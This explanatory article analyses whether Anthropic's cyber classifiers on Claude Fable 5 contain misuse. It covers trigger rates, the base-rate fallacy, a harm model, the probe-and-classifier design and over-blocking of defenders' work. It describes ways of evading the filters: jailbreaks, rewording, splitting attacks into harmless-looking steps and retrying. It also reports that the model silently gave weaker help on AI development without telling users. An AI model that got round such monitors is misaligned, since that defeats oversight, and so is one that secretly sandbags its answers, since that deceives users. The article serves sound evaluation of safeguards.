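# Can a safeguard that triggers in a few percent of sessions contain misuse of a cyber-capable AI model?

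## The claim that the safeguard fires in under 5% of sessions

Claude Fable 5 is a general-purpose AI model that the American company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. People use it to write software, analyse documents and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. It is also very good at breaking into computer systems, so Anthropic placed it behind automated filters. When a filter flags a request as too risky, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which is called a "fallback". Anthropic wrote in its launch post that the safeguards trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions, and that in its early data more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback at all.

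Anthropic relied on those filters when it opened the model to the public. If they stop most misuse, the public gets a very capable model with some interruptions. Otherwise, anyone with an account can use hacking capabilities that Anthropic had previously limited to a small group of partners.

A session is one continuous conversation or agent run, which may contain a single question about a spreadsheet or several hundred requests over a day as the model rewrites a large program. A filter, which developers call a classifier, is an automated system separate from the main model. It checks requests and outputs, and blocks or reroutes those it judges risky. If someone asks Fable 5 to write ransomware, the filter should step in before the model responds. The trigger rate is the share of sessions in which the filter fires at least once, rightly or wrongly, so a session with one flagged request counts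 the same as a session with fifty. If the filter fires in 40 of 1,000 sessions, the trigger rate is 4%.

### What the figure covers

Fable 5 launched with filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). The under-5% figure covers all three filters together, so the cyber filter's share is smaller. Anthropic did not state that share. It may be much smaller, because Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, as it acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

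Another safeguard was not among the three areas in the launch post, so the 5% may well leave it out. Anthropic had set Fable 5 to recognise requests about developing frontier AI models and to give less effective help with them, without telling the user. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and turned these silent interventions into visible fallbacks.

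The figure is Anthropic's own, published on launch day, so the sessions behind it came mostly, perhaps entirely, from before the public had the model. It is an average over all users, with no breakdown by occupation or product. The filters changed within weeks. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June and trained a stricter cyber filter before restoring the model on 1 July. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The under-5% figure predates that change, and the post gives no updated rate.

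### What a cyber-capable model can do

A cyber-capable model can find weaknesses in software and networks and exploit them with little human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability with a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

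In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Fable 5 that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, built around industrial control systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

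Real networks are often harder to attack than these simulations, which have no defenders on watch, don't penalise the model for setting off alarms, and start it with a foothold inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say whether the same was true of well-defended ones. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence, some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated the danger, because GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. AISI's results partly support this argument, since GPT-5.5 matched the April version of Mythos Preview but fell short of the May version.

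### One model with two sets of safeguards

On the day it launched Fable 5, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 runs with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic explains in a footnote that this difference is why they have separate names. The company kept the arrangement in September, when it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted users.

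Anthropic's own test results suggest how much containment depends on the filters. Box, a software company, reports the numbers from the launch chart in its blog post *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*. Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time on a test of attacks on the Firefox browser and scored 83.8% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. Fable 5 scored zero on both. For these tests, Anthropic set the filters to block requests outright instead of handing them to Opus 4.8, and nobody tried to evade the filters. The zeros are good evidence that the filters recognise undisguised attack work, which is the easiest kind to recognise.

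When the filter fires, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8. Developers who use the model through its API can receive a refusal code instead, which their software can log or act on. Tech Jack Solutions, a small technology site, points out that the code does not indicate whether the flag was warranted.

Even a person often finds it hard to tell whether a cybersecurity request is malicious, because much of the work is dual use, meaning it helps both defenders and attackers. Anthropic gives the example of scanning a codebase for vulnerabilities, which a company does to repair its own software and an intruder does to prepare an attack. Both might send exactly the same request.

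Some users also try to defeat the filter with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Within days of the launch, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its filters. Anthropic judged the case minor because weaker models could find the same flaws. But when a jailbreak fools the filter, the session is counted among the more than 95% in which the safeguard didn't fire.

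### Rates published since the launch

Since June, Anthropic has repeatedly reduced how often its safeguards intervene. In July, it said in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it expected the model's cyber filters to intervene around 85% less often than Fable 5's. Opus 5 is cheaper than Fable 5 and weaker at exploiting vulnerabilities. In August, Anthropic reported that an update had reduced Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. In September, it said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer cyber filter interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards.

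All of these figures are relative, so they cannot be used to update the launch figure. The 5% covers every filter, while the September figure covers only the cyber filter in a single product. The 5% also measures sessions, while the September figure measures interventions. If a programmer who used to be interrupted five times in a session is now interrupted twice, interventions fall by 60%, but the filter still fires in that session and the trigger rate stays the same.

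Part of the September drop also comes from a rule change. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but still not to write exploits for them, so requests that the old filter blocked on purpose now go through. Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives in one passage and 60% fewer interventions in another. It does not separate the effect of the looser rule from that of a more accurate filter, so readers cannot tell how much better the filter has become at distinguishing attackers from defenders.

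Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters can be compared on one benchmark, FrontierBench, which includes difficult coding tasks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the trigger rate of Anthropic's filters there fell from 42% to 5% with Opus 5, while the filters on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered. A filter could have a zero trigger rate on ordinary work because it is very precise or because it is lax.

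### How people have read the number

The filter also checks the 95% of sessions in which it doesn't fire, and most of them presumably pass because they contain nothing risky. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, comes close to treating those sessions as unprotected, remarking of Fable 5.1 that when interventions become rarer, so does whatever screening they were performing. A sounder worry is that an attacker whom the filter misses has the full model to work with, since by Anthropic's own account Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions where the filter doesn't fire.

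Far more of the published criticism takes the opposite view, that 5% is a sign of heavy over-blocking. Anthropic partly conceded this at launch, when it said that it had tuned the filters to be cautious and that they would catch harmless requests. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the interventions as a major complaint among developers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

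Security staff have the strongest case. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. These were only one expert's first tests, but they point to false positives, because Anthropic lists incident response among the harmless uses it does not mean to block. Box adds that security teams' sessions are not representative of all sessions. An average that includes everyone who uses Fable 5 to draft letters or tidy spreadsheets can stay below 5% even if the filter interrupts a security analyst all day.

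Benchmark results suggest that the rate can vary considerably with the type of work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% on those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. If the overall score of 22.0% is a plain average over all the tasks, the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of them, about three times the ceiling that Anthropic gave for sessions. The two rates are only loosely comparable because a task is not a session.

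Over-blocking is weak evidence that the filter contains misuse, because a filter can block a lot of legitimate defensive work and still miss an attacker who is careful to look harmless.

The third reading is that the figure is little evidence either way. Tech Jack Solutions holds this view because the figure comes from the vendor, nobody has independently verified it, and Anthropic did not specify which queries set off the filter or how often it fires on ordinary development work. This is the best supported of the three readings. Anthropic counted the sessions in which the safeguard fired, but when it published the launch figure it did not say how many of those were false alarms or how many harmful sessions the safeguard missed.

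## What a trigger rate can and cannot say about misuse

Every session in which a filter fires is either harmful or harmless, so a trigger rate is always the sum of two parts. The harmful part is the base rate (the share of all sessions that are truly harmful) multiplied by the catch rate (the share of those sessions in which the filter fires). The harmless part is the share of all sessions that are harmless multiplied by the false-positive rate (the share of those in which the filter fires anyway). As an equation:

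trigger rate = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

Of these quantities, the catch rate is the most relevant to misuse. Anthropic's launch post gives an upper limit of 5% for the trigger rate but no values for the three unknowns on the right-hand side of the equation, so the catch rate can't be calculated from the post alone.

### Three filters with the same trigger rate

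Suppose there are 10 million sessions in a month, 1,000 of them are harmful, and a filter triggers in 5% of all sessions, or 500,000. These numbers are invented. The table compares three filters with this trigger rate: a good one that catches 95% of harmful sessions, a poor one that catches 10%, and one that triggers at random.

| | Good filter | Poor filter | Random filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
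| Harmful sessions flagged | 950 | 100 | 50 |
| Harmful sessions missed | 50 | 900 | 950 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 499,050 | 499,900 | 499,950 |
| False-positive rate | 4.991% | 4.9995% | 5% |
| Flagged sessions per true hit | 526 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rates of the good filter and the poor one differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so someone who knows only the trigger rate cannot tell which of the two is running, or even rule out the random filter. Anthropic's undisguised attack tests are evidence that Fable 5's filters are not random, because the filters stopped all progress in them. The 5% trigger rate does not add to that evidence.

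The trigger rate is also a poor warning of a rise in attacks. If harmful sessions in the example grew tenfold, to 10,000, and the good filter still caught 95% of them, the trigger rate would rise from 5% to about 5.08%. Ordinary changes to the filter can change the rate much more. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to fire on a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Widening that margin could add tens of thousands of flagged sessions in the example while the number of attacks stayed the same.

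If misuse is rare, the trigger rate measures the false-positive rate, so it is a reasonable guide to how much the filter inconveniences users. Zvi Mowshowitz uses it this way in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* when he answers complaints about over-blocking. He argues that Anthropic would not have released the model without the filters, so users would have been sent back to Opus 100% of the time instead of 5%. His argument does not depend on how many attackers the filter catches.

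A safeguard's trigger rate limits the share of harmful sessions it can catch only if harmful sessions outnumber flagged ones. If 10% of sessions were harmful and the filter fired in 5%, it could catch at most half of the harmful sessions. Mowshowitz thinks the vast majority of requests are harmless, and if he is right, this limit doesn't apply.

A developer's definition of a false positive may differ from the one in the equation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 counts a block as a false positive only if Anthropic did not intend it. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless sessions, such as those of penetration testers, who attack a company's systems with its permission. These sessions count as false positives only in the equation, so when Anthropic reports fewer false positives, the equation's rate may not fall by the same proportion.

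### The base-rate fallacy

Security researchers met this arithmetic long before AI filters, in software that watches computer logs for signs of a break-in. Stefan Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), asked how often an alarm from such software points to a real intrusion. He worked out the answer with Bayes' theorem, which in the terms used above becomes:

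share of flags that are true hits = base rate × catch rate ÷ trigger rate

Leaving the base rate out of this calculation is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber sick people who do. The invented example above has the same base rate.

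Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, which gives a base rate of 1 in 50,000. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But if it caught every intrusion and its false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms would be real, or about 50 false alarms for every real one.

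Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness depends more on avoiding false alarms than on spotting intrusions. Several detectors in the studies he reviewed had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than his scenario allowed.

He also calculated that when intrusions are this rare, an event that raises no alarm is almost always harmless, however bad the detector is. In the invented example, 99.9995% of unflagged sessions are harmless with the good filter and 99.99% with the poor one. A developer could truthfully publish either figure and it would sound reassuring, but the poor filter misses 18 times as many harmful sessions.

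*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) returned to Axelsson's argument and called for researchers to analyse false positives as closely as true positives. For a filter like Fable 5's, this could mean sorting harmless flagged sessions into plain errors, sessions caught by the safety margin, and dual-use work that Anthropic blocks on purpose.

Axelsson's conclusion applies only partly to AI filters. His alarms went to a security officer with other duties, who would soon stop trusting alarms that were wrong half the time. Fable 5's filter acts without waiting for a person, and in the apps a false alarm only means that the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Anthropic can therefore tolerate one true hit in 500 flags, a ratio that would make a log monitor useless. But if Anthropic suspended accounts over single flags, nearly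 all of those accounts would belong to innocent people.

Axelsson was also asking a different question, whether to believe an alarm, and the answer depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Estimating how much misuse gets through requires the catch rate, which has almost no effect on the totals in a developer's logs.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's filters "fully saturate" its test of harmful cyber requests, meaning that they flag practically all of them. But real attackers' requests may not resemble those in the test. In the most ambitious evaluation that Axelsson reviewed, which Lincoln Labs carried out for the US defence research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply for types of attack that were new to the detectors. To estimate the catch rate in live use, someone would have to check a sample of the sessions that the filters let through.

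### Requests, sessions, accounts and attacks

Axelsson had to decide how many log records make up one event. He set the number at ten and admitted that this partly sidestepped the question. An AI filter's trigger rate also depends on the unit counted. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1 harmless request in 1,000, independently each time. It will fire in 0.1% of sessions with a single request, 4.9% of sessions with 50 requests, and 39% of agent runs with 500, although its accuracy per request is the same in all three. If Fable 5's users moved from short questions to long programming runs, the trigger rate would rise even if the filter and the amount of misuse stayed the same.

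The figure is even higher when counted by account. A user who runs 20 sessions a month, with a 5% chance of a flag in each, has a 64% chance of at least one flag that month. In practice, flags probably cluster in some accounts, because each person tends to send similar requests repeatedly. The share of accounts with a flag would then be lower than this calculation gives, but still higher than the share of sessions.

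The launch post does not define a session. It also states the claim in two ways, once about sessions in which the safeguards trigger and once about sessions that involve no fallback. The two can differ. According to the Fable 5 system card (Anthropic, 2026), the API by default blocks flagged requests rather than using a fallback, so a count of fallbacks alone would leave those requests out.

The same system card contains other small percentages that readers could mistake for trigger rates. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless prompts through the API and 0.49% on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic chose these prompts to be sensitive in subject but appropriate to answer, and they covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. The test counts refusals of single prompts, so the results are weak evidence of how often a filter interrupts a long programming session.

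Anthropic also reports that an automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of mostly simple cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. This 5% is an attack success rate, so it measures how often the safeguard failed, unlike the 5% in the launch post, which is how often the safeguard triggered.

The most useful unit for measuring misuse is the whole attack. Suppose an attacker spreads one attack over 30 sessions and the filter flags three of them. The catch rate is 10% if we count sessions and 100% if we count attacks, but neither figure shows whether the attack failed. The attacker may have reworded the three flagged requests or done those steps with another tool. Finding out would require following the attack to its end as well as counting flags.

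### Averages over different kinds of user

Box's objection that security teams' sessions are unlike the average follows from Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic blocks penetration testing, bug bounty work (finding flaws for a reward) and exploit development in Fable 5, and acknowledges that these are part of security professionals' day-to-day work. It also blocks what it calls a "large fraction" of lower-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems.

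If security workers run 2% of the sessions in the invented example and the filter fires in 80% of theirs, they account for 160,000 of the flagged sessions. The other 340,000 are spread over 9.8 million sessions, a rate of about 3.5%. The average is still 5%, but the rate for security workers is 16 times that average.

Test results point the same way. Anthropic reports that the filters on Fable 5.1 fired consistently across all the cyber capability tests it ran, and it concludes that the model gives an attacker no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. (Uplift is what a model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow.)

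Anthropic has also measured how often its filters block purely defensive work. It sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. The share blocked is close to a false-positive rate for defenders and is more informative than an average over all users, but it depends on the language model's judgement of which sessions were defensive. It also classifies sessions by task, not by who the user is. To calculate a rate for security staff as a group, Anthropic would need to know which accounts belong to them.

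### A simple model of the remaining harm

A better way to judge containment is to start from the attacks. Let 1 stand for the harm that attackers would do with Fable 5 if it had no filter and nobody monitored its use. Three quantities then determine how much of that harm remains:

- b is the share of attacks that the filter blocks, counted after the attackers have adapted to it;
- w is what a blocked attacker still achieves with weaker tools, as a fraction of the harm that the full model would have made possible;
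- d is the share of unblocked attacks that monitoring stops.

Blocked attacks contribute b × w, and attacks that escape both the filter and the monitoring contribute (1 − b) × (1 − d). Together:

remaining harm = b × w + (1 − b) × (1 − d)

With 100 attacks and the values b = 0.75, w = 0.1 and d = 0.2, again invented, the filter blocks 75 attacks. The blocked attackers turn to other tools and do a tenth of the harm, which equals 7.5 full attacks. Of the 25 attacks the filter misses, monitoring stops 5 and 20 succeed. The total harm equals 27.5 full attacks out of 100, or 0.275.

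If Anthropic had never released the model, all 100 attackers would have had to use weaker tools, and the harm would have been 0.1. In this example, the filter and the monitoring remove almost three-quarters of the harm that an unprotected release would cause, but the protected release still results in nearly three times as much harm as no release. Under Mowshowitz's comparison with no release, Fable 5 is therefore better for users but worse for the amount of misuse.

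Subtracting w, the harm without a release, from the remaining harm gives the harm that the release adds:

added harm = (1 − b) × (1 − d − w)

With the values above, this is 0.25 × 0.7, or 0.175. The added harm falls to zero if the filter blocks every attack. It can also be small with a mediocre filter, if the weaker tools attackers already have are nearly as good as Fable 5. For example, if w were 0.7 and the other values stayed the same, the release would add only 0.025, although the total harm would be much higher, at 0.725.

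Neither formula includes the trigger rate. If b equalled each filter's catch rate in the table, the good filter would leave a harm of 0.135 and the poor one 0.73, even though both would fire in 5% of sessions. In practice b is probably lower than a catch rate measured on first attempts, because attackers can reword a blocked request, try again, or split the job into parts that look harmless.

The model treats all attacks as equally harmful, so its value of b is too optimistic if the most dangerous attackers are also the best at evading filters. Suppose five of the 100 attackers would do half the harm and are skilled enough to get past the filter. The filter still blocks 75 attacks, but these account for only 39% of the harm, and the remaining harm rises from 0.275 to 0.52.

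The model also uses a fixed number of attacks. A powerful public AI model may attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and a filter that wastes their time may put some of them off. The model assumes that monitoring either stops an attack before it does any damage or has no effect, but a ban may come halfway through an attack. Flags on blocked requests may help the developer find the same person later, so b and d are not independent.

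The model omits defenders, who can use Fable 5 to find and fix weaknesses. Those fixes reduce the harm from all attacks, including those that use other tools. False positives limit this benefit, so a high trigger rate among defenders could increase harm even if the filter caught every attacker.

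## How the filter decides what to block

The share of attacks the filter blocks and the share of defenders it interrupts both depend on how it sorts requests. Anthropic describes the sorting in Fable 5's system card, the safety report it publishes with a new model.

### Two stages of checking

The first stage is a probe. A language model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small program trained to recognise patterns in those numbers, such as those that tend to appear when the model is working on an attack. This probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic and passes anything suspicious to the second stage.

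The second stage is another language model, which Anthropic trained specifically to judge cyber requests. It checks the traffic that the probe flagged, and the filter combines the results from both stages to decide whether to block the conversation.

After a block, the apps use a fallback, and the API returns a refusal by default. According to Anthropic (2026), the refusal names a category, such as cybersecurity, and developers can write their own fallback or switch on one that runs on Anthropic's servers. In some other Claude interfaces, the fallback is automatic and users cannot turn it off.

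OpenAI has used a similar fallback, rerouting requests to an older model when they look like risky cyber activity. It said this affected a very small portion of traffic. That is vaguer than Anthropic's 5% and not comparable to it, because Anthropic's figure is a share of sessions.

Using two stages saves compute. The probe needs little of it because it works on numbers the main model calculates anyway. The second model must process the conversation again, which costs money and can delay the answer, so it makes sense to use it only when the probe has flagged something.

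Two stages can also reduce false alarms. As an invented example, suppose one million harmless requests arrive, the probe flags 5% of them, and the second model upholds 2% of those flags. The second model then examines 50,000 requests instead of a million, and the filter blocks 1,000, or 0.1% of the total. The probe alone would block all 50,000.

The disadvantage is that an attack can get through if either stage misses it. If the probe catches 98% of harmful requests and the second model upholds 95% of those flags, the filter catches only 93%. A developer therefore has good reason to make the probe oversensitive and let the second model decide which flagged requests are harmful. Anthropic may have moved in this direction. Its system card for Fable 5 describes the probe as escalating suspicious traffic, while Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's probe as escalating any traffic it flags as cyber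 related. This may only be a difference in wording.

### How Anthropic trains the filter

Anthropic modelled this design on its constitutional classifiers, which date from 2025. The "constitution" is a written set of rules about what the filter should block and allow. Developers use the rules to produce training examples, then train the classifier on them. This makes the filter easier to revise, because developers can change what it blocks by rewriting the rules, generating new examples and retraining it.

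To train the cyber filter, Anthropic started with a collection of harmful cyber exchanges and altered them to resemble the kinds of jailbreak that worried it most. It then repeatedly used automated attackers to generate new attacks on the filter and added those attacks to the training data. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps on its own, because it considers them the route to widespread abuse.

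Each model needs its own probe. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's. It could reuse the second-stage model for this test, but it had to train a new probe on Opus 4.8 with the same data, so the results apply only approximately to Fable 5.

The filter appears to assess the whole conversation as well as single requests. 10a Labs, which tested the safeguards for Anthropic, found that they responded to more than risky keywords and detected an attack once enough of its pieces had appeared together. This helps with long attacks whose individual steps look ordinary, but the model will answer some of those steps before the filter detects the attack.

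The ExploitBench test asks a model to build exploits for 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and allows up to 300 turns per attempt. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%), after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic does not report how far the model had got by then. Twenty-seven turns may allow little more than preparation on a task that needs hundreds, but the model might finish a short task in that time.

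### Four kinds of cyber request

The filter is meant to block only some requests related to hacking. After restoring Fable 5 in July, Anthropic published a list that divides cyber requests into four categories. The table gives examples of each category and shows how Anthropic intended the filter to treat them at that time.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, programs that wipe data, sabotage of power or water systems, phishing that delivers malware, hiding from security software | Block all |
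| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving from machine to machine inside a network, security tests of industrial or banking systems, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
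| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to incidents, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits the first group because it considers those techniques far more useful to attackers than to defenders. It admits that the division isn't clean, since defenders regularly practise evading security software and moving data out of a network, for example, to check whether their alarms work. Anthropic blocks these requests anyway because the potential harm is high and the techniques are common in real attacks.

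High-risk dual use is harder to judge because the same action can be a crime or a paid service. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A filter with access only to the conversation cannot check either, since an attacker can also claim to have permission. Anthropic therefore planned to block the whole category until it had better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

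The rule on vulnerabilities was particularly hard to apply. In July, Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find flaws that other models could also find, but not flaws that only Fable 5 or a top expert could find. Nobody knows how well hidden a flaw is until someone has found it, so the filter would have to estimate this from the request and the work in progress. The boundary also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model, because by December several models may be able to find a flaw that only Fable 5 could find in July.

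ALICE, another company that attacked the safeguards for Anthropic, could not complete any of its assigned tasks. Although it was not trying to draw fine distinctions, it found that the filter blocked marginal dual-use cases inconsistently. This makes it difficult for defenders to plan work around the tool, since a request that goes through one day may be blocked the next.

The cyber filter does not cover every harmful use of computers. Anthropic excludes cheating in games, solving captchas, web scraping, the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, and fraud and scams that involve no malware. It has separate classifiers for some of these and does not consider others harmful. Even a perfect score for the cyber filter would therefore not measure how well Anthropic prevents online fraud.

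### The safety margin

The filter must either block a request or allow it, so Anthropic has to choose how suspicious a request must look to be blocked. A lower threshold misses fewer attacks but interrupts more defenders.

A simple formula shows why a developer might block requests that it believes to be harmless. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. Let H be the extra harm if Fable 5 answers a harmful request instead of a weaker model, and C the cost of interrupting a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when

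p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C ÷ (C + H)

If missing a harmful request is 99 times as bad as interrupting a user unnecessarily, the threshold for blocking is a 1% chance that the request is harmful. The filter should then block even a request that is 98% likely to be innocent. Anthropic does not publish a formula like this, but its account of the safety margin follows the same logic, since a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

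The formula also helps explain why Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger H and a smaller C both lower the threshold. H is larger because Fable 5 is more capable. C is smaller than it would be with a plain refusal, because users the filter interrupts usually still get an answer from Opus 4.8.

As Anthropic widens the margin, each step tends to stop fewer additional attacks and interrupt more additional defenders. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 cyber requests are harmful. With a moderate threshold, a filter might catch 90 of the harmful requests and block 600 harmless ones. With a stricter threshold, the same filter might catch 98 and block 3,000. The stricter threshold stops eight more harmful requests but blocks 2,400 more harmless ones, or 300 for each additional harmful request stopped. With any imperfect filter, moving the threshold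 reduces one type of error and increases the other. To reduce both, Anthropic has to make the filter better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The margin is also meant to absorb small failures. If a jailbreak makes a request look slightly safer than it is, the request may get past the filter but still be one of the probably harmless ones that Anthropic was blocking as a precaution. Anthropic describes the Amazon researchers' finding as a failure of this kind. The argument is reasonable for narrow jailbreaks, but a universal jailbreak would also get dangerous requests past the filter.

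Anthropic could have delayed the release until the filter was more accurate. Instead, it launched with a filter that blocked broadly and planned to make it more precise later. For the biology filter, Anthropic estimated that waiting would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Most users benefited from getting the model earlier, and the drawbacks fell mainly on people in the blocked fields.

### Tests in which nobody tries to evade the filter

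The undisguised attack tests on which Fable 5 made no progress went beyond Firefox and CyberGym. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) names four:

- Firefox, in which the model must turn a known crash in the browser's JavaScript engine into a working exploit;
- OSS-Fuzz, in which it must find a vulnerability in open-source software without hints and start to exploit it;
- CyberGym, in which it must reproduce a known vulnerability from a description;
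- CyScenarioBench, which Anthropic scores as the average success rate over a set of challenges.

Fable 5's result on OSS-Fuzz, like those on Firefox and CyberGym, must be due to the filter rather than a lack of ability. The test covered about 830 starting points in 228 software projects. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards caused at least a crash in 80% of cases and took full control of a program's execution in 13.

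The zero on OSS-Fuzz is the most informative of the four because the test gives partial credit. A simple crash, the first step towards an exploit, earns 0.2 points, and full control earns 1.0. An average of zero implies that the filter blocked the model before it caused even a crash. The Firefox score in the launch chart counts only complete exploits, so a model could make partial progress and still score zero.

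Zero successes in testing also doesn't rule out rare failures of the filter. If Fable 5 failed all 250 Firefox trials, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit of its true success rate at about 1.2%. The three ExploitBench attempts that escaped the filter suggest that the rate may not be zero. A filter failure rate of 1% may matter to an attacker who can repeat an attempt hundreds of times.

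The scores also don't show how selective the filter was. If Anthropic had blocked every request that mentioned software, Fable 5 would still have scored zero on all four tests. The CyberGym result suggests that the filter was broad, because it blocked attempts to reproduce known flaws. That task is close to the kind of vulnerability work that Anthropic considers low-risk when other models can already do it, and Opus 4.8 succeeds in 78% of CyberGym tasks.

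An external partner, which Anthropic does not name, sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. This supports the finding that the filter recognises open requests for offensive help, although single requests are easier to judge than long projects in which the harmful purpose emerges gradually.

A more useful test would include both harmful and harmless requests on similar subjects, so that a filter could not do well by blocking everything. Anthropic ran a test of this kind for Fable 5.1, using real requests to find vulnerabilities. Some concerned source code, the readable text that programmers write, and the others concerned binaries, the compiled files that a computer runs. Anthropic wants its filters to allow the source code requests and block the binary ones, because defenders usually have their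 own source code, whereas attackers often have only the binary.

Fable 5.1's filter blocked fewer of the source-code requests than Fable 5's did. It also did slightly better than Opus 5's filter, but Anthropic thinks this difference is probably noise. The filter on the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 let some of the binary requests through. These results are better evidence that a filter can distinguish between requests than the zeros at launch, because a filter can only do well here if it treats source-code and binary requests differently.

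The test still has two weaknesses. Anthropic drew the requests from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, so the sample excludes attacks that those probes missed. It also used a language model to grade the requests, so the test will not reveal any mistakes that the grader and the filter share.

### How the filters have changed since launch

Anthropic can reduce false positives by moving the threshold, making the filter more accurate or changing the rules about what to block. Moving only the threshold lets more attacks through, while improving accuracy doesn't have to. Changing the rules means Anthropic now allows something it previously tried to stop. All three can reduce interruptions by the same amount, so they should be assessed separately.

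The biology filter is the clearest example of a rewritten constitution. It blocked almost everything at first, so Anthropic says its staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asking experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training data, retrained the filter and checked that it still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research. Fable 5 now answers most everyday health questions itself, while requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model. The drop of about 85% in biology fallbacks therefore came largely from fixing obvious mistakes, which were common because the first version was so broad.

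The June retraining made the cyber filter stricter, but the rules for later models are looser. Users of Opus 5, released in July, may look for vulnerabilities in source code, and Anthropic extended this permission to Fable 5.1 in September.

This permission replaces a rule that was hard to apply with an easier one, because a filter can usually tell source code from a binary but can't easily tell whether only Fable could find a flaw. However, the new rule matches the user's intent less closely. Much of the world's important software is open source, so an attacker can get its source code as easily as a defender can. Anthropic replies that finding and reporting flaws benefits defenders more than attackers overall, and that the filter still blocks the next step, writing an exploit. Whether that is enough depends on how much work an attacker still has to do after finding a flaw.

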